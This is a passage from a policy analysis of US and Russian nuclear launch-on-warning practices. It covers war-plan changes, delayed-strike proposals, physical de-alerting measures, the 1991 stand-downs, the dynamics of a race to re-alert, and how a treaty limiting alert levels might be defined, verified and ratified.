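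Chambers and colleagues judge both countries' forces survivable enough that the United States could not be confident of preventing serious retaliation, although they note that specialists dispute this for China. A Chinese leader who accepted that judgement could wait for the explosions before launching, but waiting would be much harder for a leader who thought China might be left with only four ICBMs.

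### Changing the war plans and leaving the missiles alone

An American president could give up launching on warning without moving any missiles. The president would issue new guidance ordering Strategic Command to take the option out of its plans. Officers would stop offering it in the emergency conference and rehearsing it in exercises. The ICBM crews would stay on duty and could still fire within minutes of a valid order.

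A president who waits for nuclear explosions before launching will not launch on a false alarm, whatever Russia or China does, so a government can avoid starting a war by mistake without another state's cooperation.

Removing the option to launch on warning works only if the president keeps to the plan, since nothing would stop the president from choosing another option from the war plans while the supposed attack was still on its way. Because the president can waive it, this rule is a weaker safeguard than making missiles unable to fire for a day. Still, removing the option would change what officers recommend and what everyone has practised, which may matter a lot when there are seven minutes to decide.

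A less strict rule than riding out the whole attack could let the president fire the remaining ICBMs after the first confirmed nuclear explosion. American satellites carry sensors that detect such explosions, and warheads from submarines near the coast might explode ten minutes or more before those from Russian ICBMs reached the silos. The rule would save some missiles and still rule out starting a war because of a false alarm from a faulty chip or a research rocket. But one explosion might be an accident or a limited strike, so it would not prove that hundreds more warheads were coming.

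Chambers and colleagues considered a secret change to the plans and warned of a significant risk that adversaries would learn of it. If the change were public, adversaries would know about it without spying. Their wider objection is that giving up prompt nuclear use would weaken deterrence and make allies doubt American protection.

Much of that objection concerns the ability to launch quickly in general, not just launching on warning. Chambers and colleagues also want the president to be able to respond quickly after an enemy uses nuclear weapons in a regional war, and to destroy enemy weapons before they are fired. They consider the regional case the most likely and a massive attack on American silos the least likely, though the most serious. Changing only the launch-on-warning option would leave the missiles ready for both of the other purposes, so it would give up less than slowing the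 missiles down.

Other states could not verify that the United States had given up launching on warning. War plans are secret, and in satellite images a missile whose crew has orders to wait looks the same as one whose crew expects to fire on warning. Even if the United States published its new guidance, Russia could not rule out a secret annex or a change of mind during a crisis.

This makes the step a poor way to reassure Russia, but it also weakens the claim that it would invite an attack. A Russian planner who is 90% sure the promise is genuine must still expect about 54 ICBMs to be available for retaliation, and accept a one in ten chance of facing all 400. Critics cannot easily argue both that the promise is worthless because nobody can check it and that it is dangerous because Russia would believe it. They can argue that Russia might learn the truth through espionage, and that Washington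 would have no way of knowing if it had.

If one state gives up launching on warning, the other may still do it. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and Russia each run a 0.15% annual risk of launching by mistake. Removing the American risk would halve the combined risk, from 0.30% to 0.15%. If Russia's risk were three times America's, the combined risk would fall only from 0.60% to 0.45%.

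American targeting may contribute to the Russian risk. For decades the United States has planned for "damage limitation", destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this encourages Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. An American promise to ride out an attack would not reduce their fear of an American first strike, since the same missiles would still be ready to launch one.

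Command posts would also remain vulnerable, so a president who feared being killed or cut off would still feel pressure to order retaliation early. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* says the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States would still have retaliated devastatingly after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. Kadlec's testimony describes new airborne command posts and aircraft to relay orders to submarines. Chambers and colleagues warn that the present system is better suited to a sudden missile attack than to a long war in which an enemy has already been attacking satellites and computer networks. Better communications would make a ride-out policy easier to keep, but they take years to build.

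### Ordering a strike now and launching it later

One proposal, which Winnefeld (2019) calls "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, tries to deal directly with the threat to the president. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed letting the president order retaliation during the warning but delay the strike by a few hours. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order.

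| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Ready missiles retaliate | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order | Retaliation depends on a surviving leader who can reach the forces | A close call |
| Order a delayed strike | Submarines, bombers and surviving ICBMs retaliate, even if the president dies | The president cancels the strike |

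Winnefeld worried that an uncertain president might either fail to answer a real attack or answer an imaginary one. After watching many exercises, he thought presidents were very likely to be uncertain in the crucial minutes. A delayed order also lets a president who survives change the response once it is clear what the enemy has done.

Launch orders already include a launch time, so some of what a delayed, cancellable order requires is in place. Cancelling the order would be harder, because every crew that received it would also have to receive the cancellation. Submarine crews avoid transmitting, so they may not confirm that they have it. A crew that missed the cancellation would launch, whereas today a crew that receives no message does not.

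Winnefeld accepts that the plan could fail if a false warning led to an order and then either the president died with no successor at hand or the whole command system broke down in peacetime. He considers this combination extremely unlikely. That would be right if the failures were independent, but one cyberattack could cause several of them. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, concede that an adversary might feed a convincing false signal into several systems and then disrupt communications. They answer that because no bombs would have fallen, several hours and alternative channels would be available. A president might also give the order on weaker evidence, knowing there was time to withdraw it.

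Supporters disagree about whether the delayed order should replace launching on warning. Winnefeld would add it as an option but keep immediate launch for a president who is certain of an attack, so the existing risk remains whenever a president is certain and wrong. Falcone and colleagues want the delayed order to replace launch under attack. Their version protects better against a mistaken launch but gives up more of the ICBM force. It would also come closer to fixing the weakness that a simple change to the war plans leaves.

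### What American administrations have decided

Some U.S. officials have had doubts about launching on warning for nearly as long as it has been an official option. A Carter administration critique in the National Security Archive collection accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

In 2009 a bipartisan commission led by two former defense secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, rejected de-alerting and recommended giving the American and Russian presidents more time and information instead. The Obama administration reached a similar conclusion in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. According to Chambers and colleagues, the administration decided that lowering ICBM alert rates could tempt an adversary to attack before the missiles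 were ready again. That objection applies to physically slowing the missiles but not to changing the war plans, because the missiles would stay ready. The administration also considered a mobile ICBM as a way to gain decision time, but chose to replace Minuteman with another silo-based missile.

President Obama's employment guidance of June 2013 directed the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack but to look for ways to reduce its role in planning, on the grounds that a disarming surprise attack had become much less likely. The Trump administration's 2018 review put more weight on speed, calling for forces that could act "as promptly as is necessary to pose credible threats".

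The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept the capability to launch under attack, but said that the United States did not rely on it for a credible response and had arranged its forces to withstand an initial attack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a research institute that favours strong nuclear forces, published 15 commentaries on the review, and all the contributors found it largely consistent with earlier policy.

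Officials have kept the option to launch on warning, even though dropping it should sacrifice little if the policy is already not to rely on it. They have done so because an option can deter even when nobody plans to use it, and because they cannot rule out the rare attack in which it would matter. People disagree over whether these benefits justify the risk of a mistaken launch, and public estimates of that risk vary far too widely to settle the question.

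The second Trump administration has not produced a new posture review. *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 document was sufficient. Two weeks later Kadlec announced a narrower Nuclear Strategy Review. It covers the size of the strategic force and possible new weapons for regional wars, according to *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026).

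That review was still under way in September. When Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed it in August, they talked about limited nuclear options in regional wars. Correll told reporters that the department wanted to give the president "decision space", according to Breaking Defense (2026). He was describing a wider choice of responses rather than more time to choose one. Published accounts of their remarks contain nothing about launching on warning, and both men said that declared policy on nuclear use would stay the same.

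The review could still affect the option indirectly. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation, which might give Russia and China less reason to fire early. Putting more warheads on the ICBMs would give an American president more reason to do so. The Pentagon must report to Congress before new employment guidance takes effect, but the Arms Control Association warned in August that the public description may reveal little.

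### What Congress allows

Congress has made it harder to lower the alert level of American ICBMs than to change the plans for using them. For years, its annual defence authorisation acts have barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce, or prepare to reduce, the missiles' responsiveness or alert level. The same provision has barred reducing the deployed force below 400 missiles. It makes exceptions for maintenance and for work on safety, security and reliability.

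That ban would plainly cover taking missiles off alert, but probably not removing the launch-on-warning option from the war plans, since every missile would be as ready as before. Opponents could argue that "responsiveness" includes the plans for using a missile as well as its hardware, and Congress could broaden the ban if a president tried to remove the option. The president's authority as commander-in-chief would be a strong counterargument, because a president can already decide not to fire on a warning.

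Some members of Congress want to end "hair-trigger" alert. Representative Jim McGovern has sponsored a House resolution that urges the United States to do so, based on the programme of the Back from the Brink disarmament campaign. Such resolutions are nonbinding and would not lift the spending ban even if they passed.

In 2018 the House also proposed a study of the benefits and risks of reducing the role of launch under attack in American planning. A compromise with the Senate replaced this with a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The resulting report, by Chambers and colleagues, recommended keeping the option to launch under attack and better preparing presidents and their advisers to use it.

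## Physical steps that slow a launch, and the risk of a race to undo them

Changing war plans alone leaves the missiles ready to fire. De-alerting makes a reversible physical change to a weapon or its launcher, so that crews need hours, days or months to prepare a launch. In a crisis, however, leaders may want to return their missiles to alert, and critics fear that two states racing to do so could end up in a war neither intended.

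### Ways to slow a missile

In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) proposed, as a first step, that maintenance crews pin open the switch that lets a Minuteman missile's engine ignite. No remote command could then launch the missile until a crew entered the silo, removed the pin and closed the switch. Karas (2001) compared more drastic measures in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on American nuclear weapons. Most of the delay figures and judgements below come from these two studies.

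| Step | Delay added | How crews undo it | Can outsiders see it? | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take launch keys from crews | However long it takes to return them | Bring back the keys | No | Silo as strong as before, but no early launch |
| Pin open the ignition switch | Hours, or longer for a whole force | Enter each silo and remove the pin | Only by inspecting the missile | As above |
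| Remove or disable a guidance or power part | Hours to days | Refit the part | Only by inspection, and a hidden backup part could defeat it | As above |
| Block the silo lid | Hours or more per silo | Bring a crane or bulldozer | Partly, since a light imitation can look like a heavy mound | As above, but an attacker could destroy the cranes |
| Store warheads apart | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds | Transport and refit the warheads | Yes, by satellite and inspection | Worse, because a known depot is an easy target |
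| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | Sail closer | Only if a submarine reveals its position | Submarine stays hidden |
| Put submarines at longer notice | 18 hours to several days | Finish the launch preparations | No | Submarine stays hidden |

Removing the keys is the weakest of these steps because it leaves the missile untouched. Storing warheads apart from their missiles is the strongest and the easiest to check, but it is expensive and slow to reverse. Karas cites an earlier estimate by Blair that refitting warheads to the whole American ICBM force would take years because the Air Force had little transport equipment and few trained crews. A Russian critic objected that his country would need secure storage for 180 to 200 warheads at each missile division, and electronic dummies to keep the empty missiles in working order. Moving warheads also creates opportunities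 for theft.

Delaying a launch is easier with submarines. In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were travelling to their patrol areas on "modified alert", about 18 hours from being able to launch because their crews still had to do jobs such as taking the flood plates off the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues wanted every submarine to be at least 24 hours from being able to launch. American crews could add to the delay by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

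Moving submarines out of range mainly helps the other side's leaders. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004), which summarises a RAND study Mosher led the year before, estimates that an American submarine close to Russia could strike in about ten minutes. If the submarines had to sail for a day before they could fire, Russian leaders would have less reason to keep missiles ready to launch on warning. RAND examined ten options, and its plan began with moving the submarines and slowing the launch of 150 silo-based ICBMs, about a third of the American total at the time. The United States would take both steps alone within a year. The two countries would take equal numbers of silo missiles off alert only after five to seven years, with sensors on the silos to monitor the change.

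Russia's truck-mounted missiles need different steps. They can fire through the sliding roofs of their garages, so Blair and colleagues suggested altering the roofs or disabling the launchers for a few hours. Karas adds that because these missiles survive by dispersing, the trucks must still be able to drive away, and crews should be able to reverse the change in the field.

### The stand-downs of 1991

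The United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of nuclear weapons off alert in the autumn of 1991. That August, a failed coup in Moscow had left the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff for three days. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers to stand down. The Air Force had kept about 30% of them on runway alert. Its crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and stored them.

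Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. Crews disabled the Minuteman IIs by pinning open their safety switches. According to Blair and colleagues, these actions took only a few days.

Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness with their weapons in storage, and confined the rail-mobile missiles to their garrisons. Over the following months both countries also withdrew many thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from their armies and navies.

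The two leaders did this without negotiating a treaty or agreeing on inspections. Bush said that opening talks on short-range weapons "would only perpetuate these systems". Satellites could observe bombers on runways and submarines in port, but not whether a pin had been inserted in a switch inside a silo. The START I arms control treaty, which the two countries had signed that July, provided for missile inspections but did not enter into force until December 1994, so for the first three years each side largely had to take the other's word about its silos.

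American bombers are still off daily alert 35 years after the stand-down, though crews could load them again within days. The Minuteman IIs and the Poseidon missiles never returned to alert because the United States scrapped them, as it had already agreed to do under START I. Karas calls this "deactivation", to distinguish it from de-alerting weapons that a state expects to need again.

The record on short-range weapons is more disputed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026) reprints Bush's speech with a note that the speech reflected hopes for a more benign world than the one that followed. In the same issue, Edelman and colleagues accuse Moscow of breaking that period's agreements and rebuilding a short-range arsenal of about 2,000 weapons.

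Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, point out that none of the stand-downs proved destabilising, despite warnings at the time. The stand-downs are good evidence that states can take such steps quickly and without a treaty. They are weaker evidence about the risk of a race to re-alert, because both countries kept thousands of other warheads ready and most of the missiles they stood down were due to be scrapped. The bomber stand-downs come closest to testing that risk, but missiles on alert protected both countries throughout.

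Later changes were smaller. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reload the targets within seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident without a target would automatically switch back to its wartime target. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-alert* describes alert levels after the early stand-downs as "immune to major changes".

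### Britain's notice to fire

In 1998 Britain slowed its whole strategic force. Its Strategic Defence Review reduced patrols to one submarine with 48 warheads and put that submarine at a "notice to fire" measured in days, compared with a few minutes during the Cold War.

In the same review, Britain declined to end continuous patrols or store the warheads ashore. It reasoned that sending a submarine to sea as tension rose could make a crisis worse, and that separating the warheads might force a government to decide earlier and in more haste. Britain took the danger of a re-alerting race seriously and chose a longer notice to fire, which the crew could shorten unseen. Because the submarine stayed hidden, the longer notice left it almost as well protected. But other states cannot check the notice, so it does little to reassure them.

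### How a race would work

Suppose that two states have taken all their missiles off alert, and that one of them secretly begins to restore its force. The other needs time to notice and then more time to restore its own. For a while the first state may be able to launch when the second cannot:

*window = other side's detection delay + other side's re-alerting time − first side's re-alerting time*

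If each side needs 24 hours to re-alert and detection takes six, the window is 6 + 24 − 24 = 6 hours.

| Detection delay | First side's re-alerting time | Other side's re-alerting time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 54 hours |
| 6 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours | None |

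In the third row, the first side is ready a full day before the other notices. Pins and small parts carry this risk because crews can restore them quickly and with little visible activity.

Slowing both sides equally leaves the window the same length. If each side needed a month to re-alert and detection still took six hours, the window would still be six hours, although the two governments would have most of a month to talk. Faster detection shortens the window, and so does matching the two sides' re-alerting times. Karas made "timing equivalence" one of his tests for a stable arrangement and found no measure that convincingly met all of them.

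Matching the time each side would need to return its forces to alert is hard because the forces differ. When Karas wrote, restoring one Russian SS-18 would have returned ten warheads to alert, while the United States could have put bombers back on alert in days and sent more submarines to sea. A state could also gain an advantage with weapons the agreement did not cover.

The formula overstates the advantage by treating each force as coming back all at once. If each side can restore ten missiles a day, a six-hour head start gives a lead of two or three missiles. Those missiles could achieve almost nothing against hundreds of silos if they carried one warhead each, but with ten each they could aim two warheads at each of 10 to 15 silos. ICBM warheads also take about half an hour to arrive, so a shorter window is useless for an ICBM attack.

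A race can begin even if neither side wants war, because a government that restores its missiles to launch readiness as a precaution looks much like one preparing to attack. Its rival then has a reason to restore its own weapons quickly, and perhaps to strike valuable targets with the first ones ready. Kristensen and McKinzie give the example of Russia attacking American submarine bases while many submarines are still in port.

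American officials have raised this objection since before the 1991 stand-downs. In 1989 Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships in a period of tension could send an exaggerated signal. In 1991 he ordered the weapons off the ships anyway. In 1999 a Pentagon official, Ted Warner, told Congress that putting warheads back on missiles "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". The Obama administration kept ICBMs on alert in 2010 for much the same reason. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they could read had analysed such a crisis, and that those which had were secret.

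### Whether a head start would be worth having

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because both countries already plan to ready more weapons in a crisis by sending submarines to sea, dispersing mobile missiles and loading bombers. A rival could mistake any of these steps for preparation to attack. That danger does exist today, but falling behind would be more dangerous if every weapon had been de-alerted, because the state would have no warheads ready instead of the hundreds it has now.

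Their stronger argument is that a race lasting three months would be preferable to one lasting three hours, because leaders would have time to think. Karas makes a similar point by comparing the two sides to gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they have a chance to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

Retired American and Russian generals quoted by Common Dreams (2015) argued that a race to re-alert would never start, since a country that had given up launch on warning would have no need to re-alert. This assumes that both governments would still see no need in a crisis, but Karas thought a serious crisis might well lead them to re-alert.

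A stronger reply is that a window is useless to an attacker if the victim can still retaliate after it closes. The plan by Blair and colleagues would have left six American submarines hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads. The submarines would have needed 24 hours' notice to launch, so they could not have retaliated at once, but Russia could not have prevented them from retaliating the next day. The force has to survive and be able to receive orders, but it does not have to be able to fire within minutes.

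Kristensen and McKinzie asked what would happen if every strategic weapon were off alert. Using 2012 forces, they estimated that 88 American and 37 Russian warheads in silos would survive a surprise attack that aimed two warheads at each silo. They calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each could cause more than 115 million casualties if they exploded over American cities. Given those figures, no sane leader would attack in the hope of gain.

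In the same estimates, 921 American and 893 Russian warheads could escape the attack if the alert forces launched on warning. The lower numbers also depend on crews still being able to prepare the surviving missiles after hundreds of nuclear explosions. If the warheads were in a depot instead of on the missiles, a surviving silo might contain nothing that could retaliate.

### When the reply fails

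Kristensen and McKinzie imagine two countries, each with only ten missiles, ten warheads per missile and nothing at sea. Even if an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and its ten warheads could destroy ten cities. They consider that an unacceptable risk for the attacker, and it would be for a leader who expected peace to continue. But a leader convinced that the other side would fire within hours might accept that risk rather than face an attack by as many as 100 warheads.

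The reply is weakest for a country with few survivable weapons. In 1997 Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea, and one or two of its 40-odd regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field. An enemy that could track two submarines might hope to destroy nearly all of Russia's nuclear force before Russia could undo the steps that slow a launch. A longer delay would also give the enemy more time to find the submarines. China would face a similar problem if its few submarines were in port and its warheads in storage.

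It also fails if an attack destroys the leaders who would order retaliation, or their means of reaching the submarines. It does not satisfy planners who want to do more than retaliate. If they aim to destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched, a six-hour delay matters even if their country has 500 warheads at sea.

One way to reduce the risk of a race is to keep part of the force on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie proposed first taking two-thirds of the Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s off alert, which would have left about 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert. NTI's tiered force is also meant to remove the pressure to rush the other weapons back onto alert.

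Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, doubted that this would work. He modelled a first strike on forces with 500 alert warheads on each side, and found that fewer Russian missiles would survive than if the strike hit the actual force of 2005. He assumed Russia would continue to put several warheads on each silo missile and keep few submarines at sea, because its military had resisted changing either practice. Russia would still fear a first strike and want to launch on warning. The 500 warheads would also remain available for a mistaken launch.

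Podvig's objection has less force for the United States, because most of its warheads that would survive an attack are at sea. If about 485 warheads are on patrol, as estimated in the previous section, the United States could pin the switches of all its ICBMs and have little to fear from losing a race to undo that step. Russia could not safely do the same unless it put more submarines to sea or more mobile missiles in the field.

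### Taking missiles off alert in secret

Podvig proposed taking the entire force off alert in secret, which a state could do alone. A de-alerted missile cannot be launched by mistake, even if no foreign inspector has seen it. If crews sometimes secretly put missiles back on alert, an enemy could never know when to attack and would have to assume that the missiles were ready. Podvig argued that secret de-alerting would add no new instability in a crisis because neither side could see the other re-alert.

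De-alerting in secret would work much better with pins and longer notice for submarine launches than with warhead storage, which satellites can observe. Podvig accepted that crews would need new methods, and that designing them might require secret knowledge of the command system. A leak could be dangerous if it revealed when a vulnerable force was off alert. The US congressional ban on spending to lower ICBM alert levels would also be an obstacle.

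Slowing launches in secret also has no direct effect on the other side's behaviour. If the United States secretly made its ICBMs slower to launch, Russian commanders would have the same reasons as before to launch on warning.

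## What a treaty on alert levels would need

A treaty could give both sides a reason to lengthen the time they need to launch their missiles, because each could verify that the other was doing the same. No U.S.-Russian treaty has capped the number of missiles ready for prompt launch, so negotiators would have to write the central provisions from scratch. They would need to decide which missiles count as ready, how many to allow, how to verify compliance, and what happens if one side wants to return missiles to alert during a crisis.

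### What counts as ready

The simplest definition would count a missile as on prompt launch if its crew could fire it within a set time of an order, say 24 hours. That delay is what matters in a false alarm, but inspectors cannot measure it, because it depends on staffing, training and procedures. Other states learn little from a figure that a government announces about itself, as with Britain's notice to fire.

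A definition based on hardware is easier to check than one based on launch delay, because an inspector looks for an object instead of estimating a time. The treaty would list approved ways of slowing a missile, such as a pinned ignition switch or a warhead in storage, and would count every other loaded missile as ready. To measure the delay each method adds, crews could undo it while officers from the other side time them. A state could still shorten the delay later by training its crews to work faster or hiding spare parts near the silos.

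The definition also has to cover bombers. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists paper, quotes the Obama administration's explanation that few or no bombers carried nuclear weapons from day to day. A treaty on alert levels would have to make that practice a requirement. Otherwise a state could take its missiles off alert and put nuclear-armed bombers back on alert.

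### A percentage or three tiers

NTI has proposed two forms the limit could take. One is a percentage cut, starting with ICBMs, and the other is three tiers of readiness, with a few hundred warheads in the first. American bomber weapons already fall into something like those tiers. By Knox's figures, no bombers are loaded in normal times, about 300 weapons are at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days, and about 480 more are in a depot in New Mexico, weeks away from use.

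Missiles are harder to treat equally because the two countries divide their warheads differently between land and sea. The United States has 400 warheads on land-based missiles and about 970 on submarines, while Knox puts Russia's at 878 on land-based missiles and 640 on submarines. The table applies four possible rules to these numbers. It counts every loaded warhead as ready, which overstates the readiness of submarines in port.

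| Rule | American warheads slowed | Russian warheads slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each country's land-based missile warheads | 200 (15% of all its missile warheads) | 439 (29%) |
| All land-based missile warheads | 400 (29%) | 878 (58%) |
| 30% of all missile warheads, each country choosing which | 411 | 455 |
| No more than 300 ready warheads each | 1,070 (78%) | 1,218 (80%) |

A rule about land-based missiles would cover twice as large a share of Russia's force as of America's. NTI accepts that, because Russia depends on ICBMs, the United States may also need to take a limited step involving its submarines.

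Letting each country choose which warheads to slow would reduce the danger least in Russia, where it is greatest, although it looks fairer. The United States could meet the 30% rule by slowing every ICBM and 11 warheads at sea, and would then have no silo missiles left to launch on warning. Russia could meet it by slowing about half of its land-based warheads, which would leave 423 ready to launch. Its commanders would have the same reason as before to fire those early.

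The ceiling of 300 has a similar flaw. Three American submarines on patrol, carrying about 90 warheads each, would nearly fill the American quota and would survive an attack. Unless Russia kept more submarines at sea, it would have to fill much of its quota with missiles in silos and garrisons. Podvig found the same problem with a small alert force.

Neither a ceiling nor a percentage cut suits China. SIPRI estimates that China has perhaps 34 warheads with operational forces, so a ceiling of 300 would let it expand its ready force almost ninefold. A 50% cut would take only 17 warheads off alert, yet China would have to open its silo fields to foreign inspectors to prove it. A freeze would hold China at 34 while its rivals kept hundreds. NTI's proposed norm against adopting prompt launch at all may fit better, since China is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage. But China is building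 the satellites, radars and silos for an early-warning counterstrike, so accepting the norm would become a larger concession every year.

### Checking silos and submarines

Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the covered objects on its front end to check the declared number of warheads. The same kind of visit could check whether a switch in a silo had been pinned to prevent launch. Revealing a silo's condition does not make it easier to destroy, because it cannot move and both sides already know where it is.

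New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Suppose a treaty required the United States to make 300 silo missiles slower to launch, and Russian inspectors used all ten visits to open one randomly chosen silo each time. If American crews had secretly restored 30 missiles to fast launch, the inspectors would have a 66% chance of finding at least one within a year. With 75 restored, the chance would be 95%. With three, it would be 10%, but three extra fast-launch missiles would make little difference to either side's security.

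Those figures assume that crews cannot put a pin back while the inspectors are driving to the silo. Numbered seals that break when someone opens the switch would prevent that, because the crew could not repair them.

Random visits are useless against a state that decides to restore its whole force within a day. Detecting that requires sensors that report continuously, like those RAND proposed for silos. They could cut the detection delay from months to minutes, which would shorten any head start. But if each of 400 sensors failed once in ten years, there would be 40 failures a year, and each might at first look like the start of re-alerting. The treaty would need a quick way to resolve such cases, perhaps by letting the other side's inspectors visit within hours.

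NTI says that checking submarine missiles would be more difficult. Inspectors can count a submarine's warheads in port because the crew cannot add more at sea, but the crew can finish launch preparations far from any inspector. Inspectors could detect those preparations with a seal on a launch tube or a guidance part, but only after the submarine returned to port, perhaps weeks later. A device that reported sooner would have to transmit, and a transmission could help an enemy find the submarine.

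Proof that a submarine was staying out of range would also reveal its location. Truck-mounted missiles have a milder version of this problem because they can carry sensors safely in garrison but not after they disperse.

The states could instead limit how many submarines go to sea, and use satellites to verify the limit by counting those in port. But submarines in port are easy targets, so this would be a bad trade. It may be better to accept weak verification for submarines, since most of the pressure to launch early comes from silo-based missiles. Submarines patrolling close to Russia are an exception, because they also add to that pressure.

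### Crises, withdrawal and ratification

If a treaty banned re-alerting outright, a frightened government would have to choose between the treaty and its own safety. A treaty that allowed re-alerting after notice might be more likely to survive a crisis. START I set a precedent by letting either side disperse its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers in a crisis as long as it notified the other. A treaty on alert levels could require a day's notice before either side removed a pin to re-alert a missile, immediately give the other side the same right, and require both to hold an emergency meeting. The notice might cause alarm, but probably less than a surprise report from 50 silo sensors would.

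The meetings would need a standing body, like New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. Such bodies work only while both governments want them to. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025), a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission of American, Russian and German experts, finds that the equivalent body under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could not resolve complaints about violations.

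Withdrawal clauses are a weak safeguard for this kind of treaty. New START required three months' notice, and destroyed missiles take years to replace. But a crew can remove a missile's safety pin in an hour, so a state that had decided to restore its alert level would gain little by giving notice first. The protection has to come from the physical measures themselves, and those that take longer to reverse, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, protect more.

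Clauses on duration and withdrawal could still reassure a government that the treaty would not bind it indefinitely. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes a five-year treaty that the parties could extend for another five. The United States could leave if China's arsenal grew too large, and Russia could leave if American missile defences grew too large. The treaty should also say whether a party may suspend it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it claimed a right to do so under the general law of treaties, and the United States replied that New START had no provision for suspension.

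In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, which means 67 votes if every senator takes part, more than either party has. Both houses would also have to fund the pins, seals and inspectors and lift the ban on spending to lower ICBM alert levels. Fella and colleagues point to an executive agreement as an easier route, because it needs only a simple majority in each house. Congress used one for a 1972 limit on missile launchers. Russian approval can be slow too. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, took seven years to approve START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but never entered into force.

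### The de-targeting pledge of 1994

In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by the end of May the United States and Russia would not routinely aim strategic missiles at each other. The promise required no legislative approval and almost no new equipment. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made the same promise for their countries in 1998.

Nobody outside either military could tell whether it was keeping its promise about where its missiles were aimed. A missile's target is a computer setting, and an inspector could read it only by seeing data that both countries guard closely. Even after an inspection, crews could change the target back before the inspector left the base.

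On the American side, the pledge offered some protection against an accidental launch. The United States re-aimed its missiles at the open ocean, so one that launched without an order would probably fall into the sea. The pledge made no difference in a false alarm, because crews assign targets after a launch order arrives. Even if both sides had fully kept the promise, neither president would have gained any time to decide.

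### Choosing a legal form

The table compares the legal forms for a joint step on alert levels.

| | Treaty | Political commitment | Reciprocated unilateral steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A year to a decade of talks, then ratification | One summit | Days or weeks |
| Durability | Fixed term, with notice before withdrawal | As long as the leaders value it | As long as each state chooses |
| Verification | Inspections, seals and data exchanges | Satellites, and visits if both agree | Mostly satellites |
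| U.S. approval | Two-thirds of the Senate, and money from both houses | None for the promise itself | None for the order itself |

The congressional spending ban would obstruct all three for ICBMs, and none of them for submarines.

Fella and colleagues regard treaties as the most stable form of agreement and want them to remain the main goal, even though political commitments are easier to get. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which shaped American missile defence policy for decades before the United States withdrew in 2002. A treaty also gives inspectors a legal right to enter a foreign missile base, which would be hard to establish through a joint statement.

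Every bilateral U.S.-Russian nuclear arms treaty has expired or collapsed, while American bombers have remained off daily alert since 1991 without a treaty requiring it. That step lasted partly because the United States gave up little and still had submarines available to retaliate. Whether a step lasts may therefore depend less on its legal form than on whether the state can comply without feeling exposed. For an American step on ICBMs, a unilateral order might last as long as a treaty. Russia would give up more and have better reason to demand inspections in return.

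Political commitments have lasted best when they set up something useful. Fella and colleagues note that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which pass messages between Washington and Moscow, still operate. But the Strategic Stability Dialogue, which the two governments opened in 2021 to prepare for later agreements, has not met since January 2022.

### The end of New START

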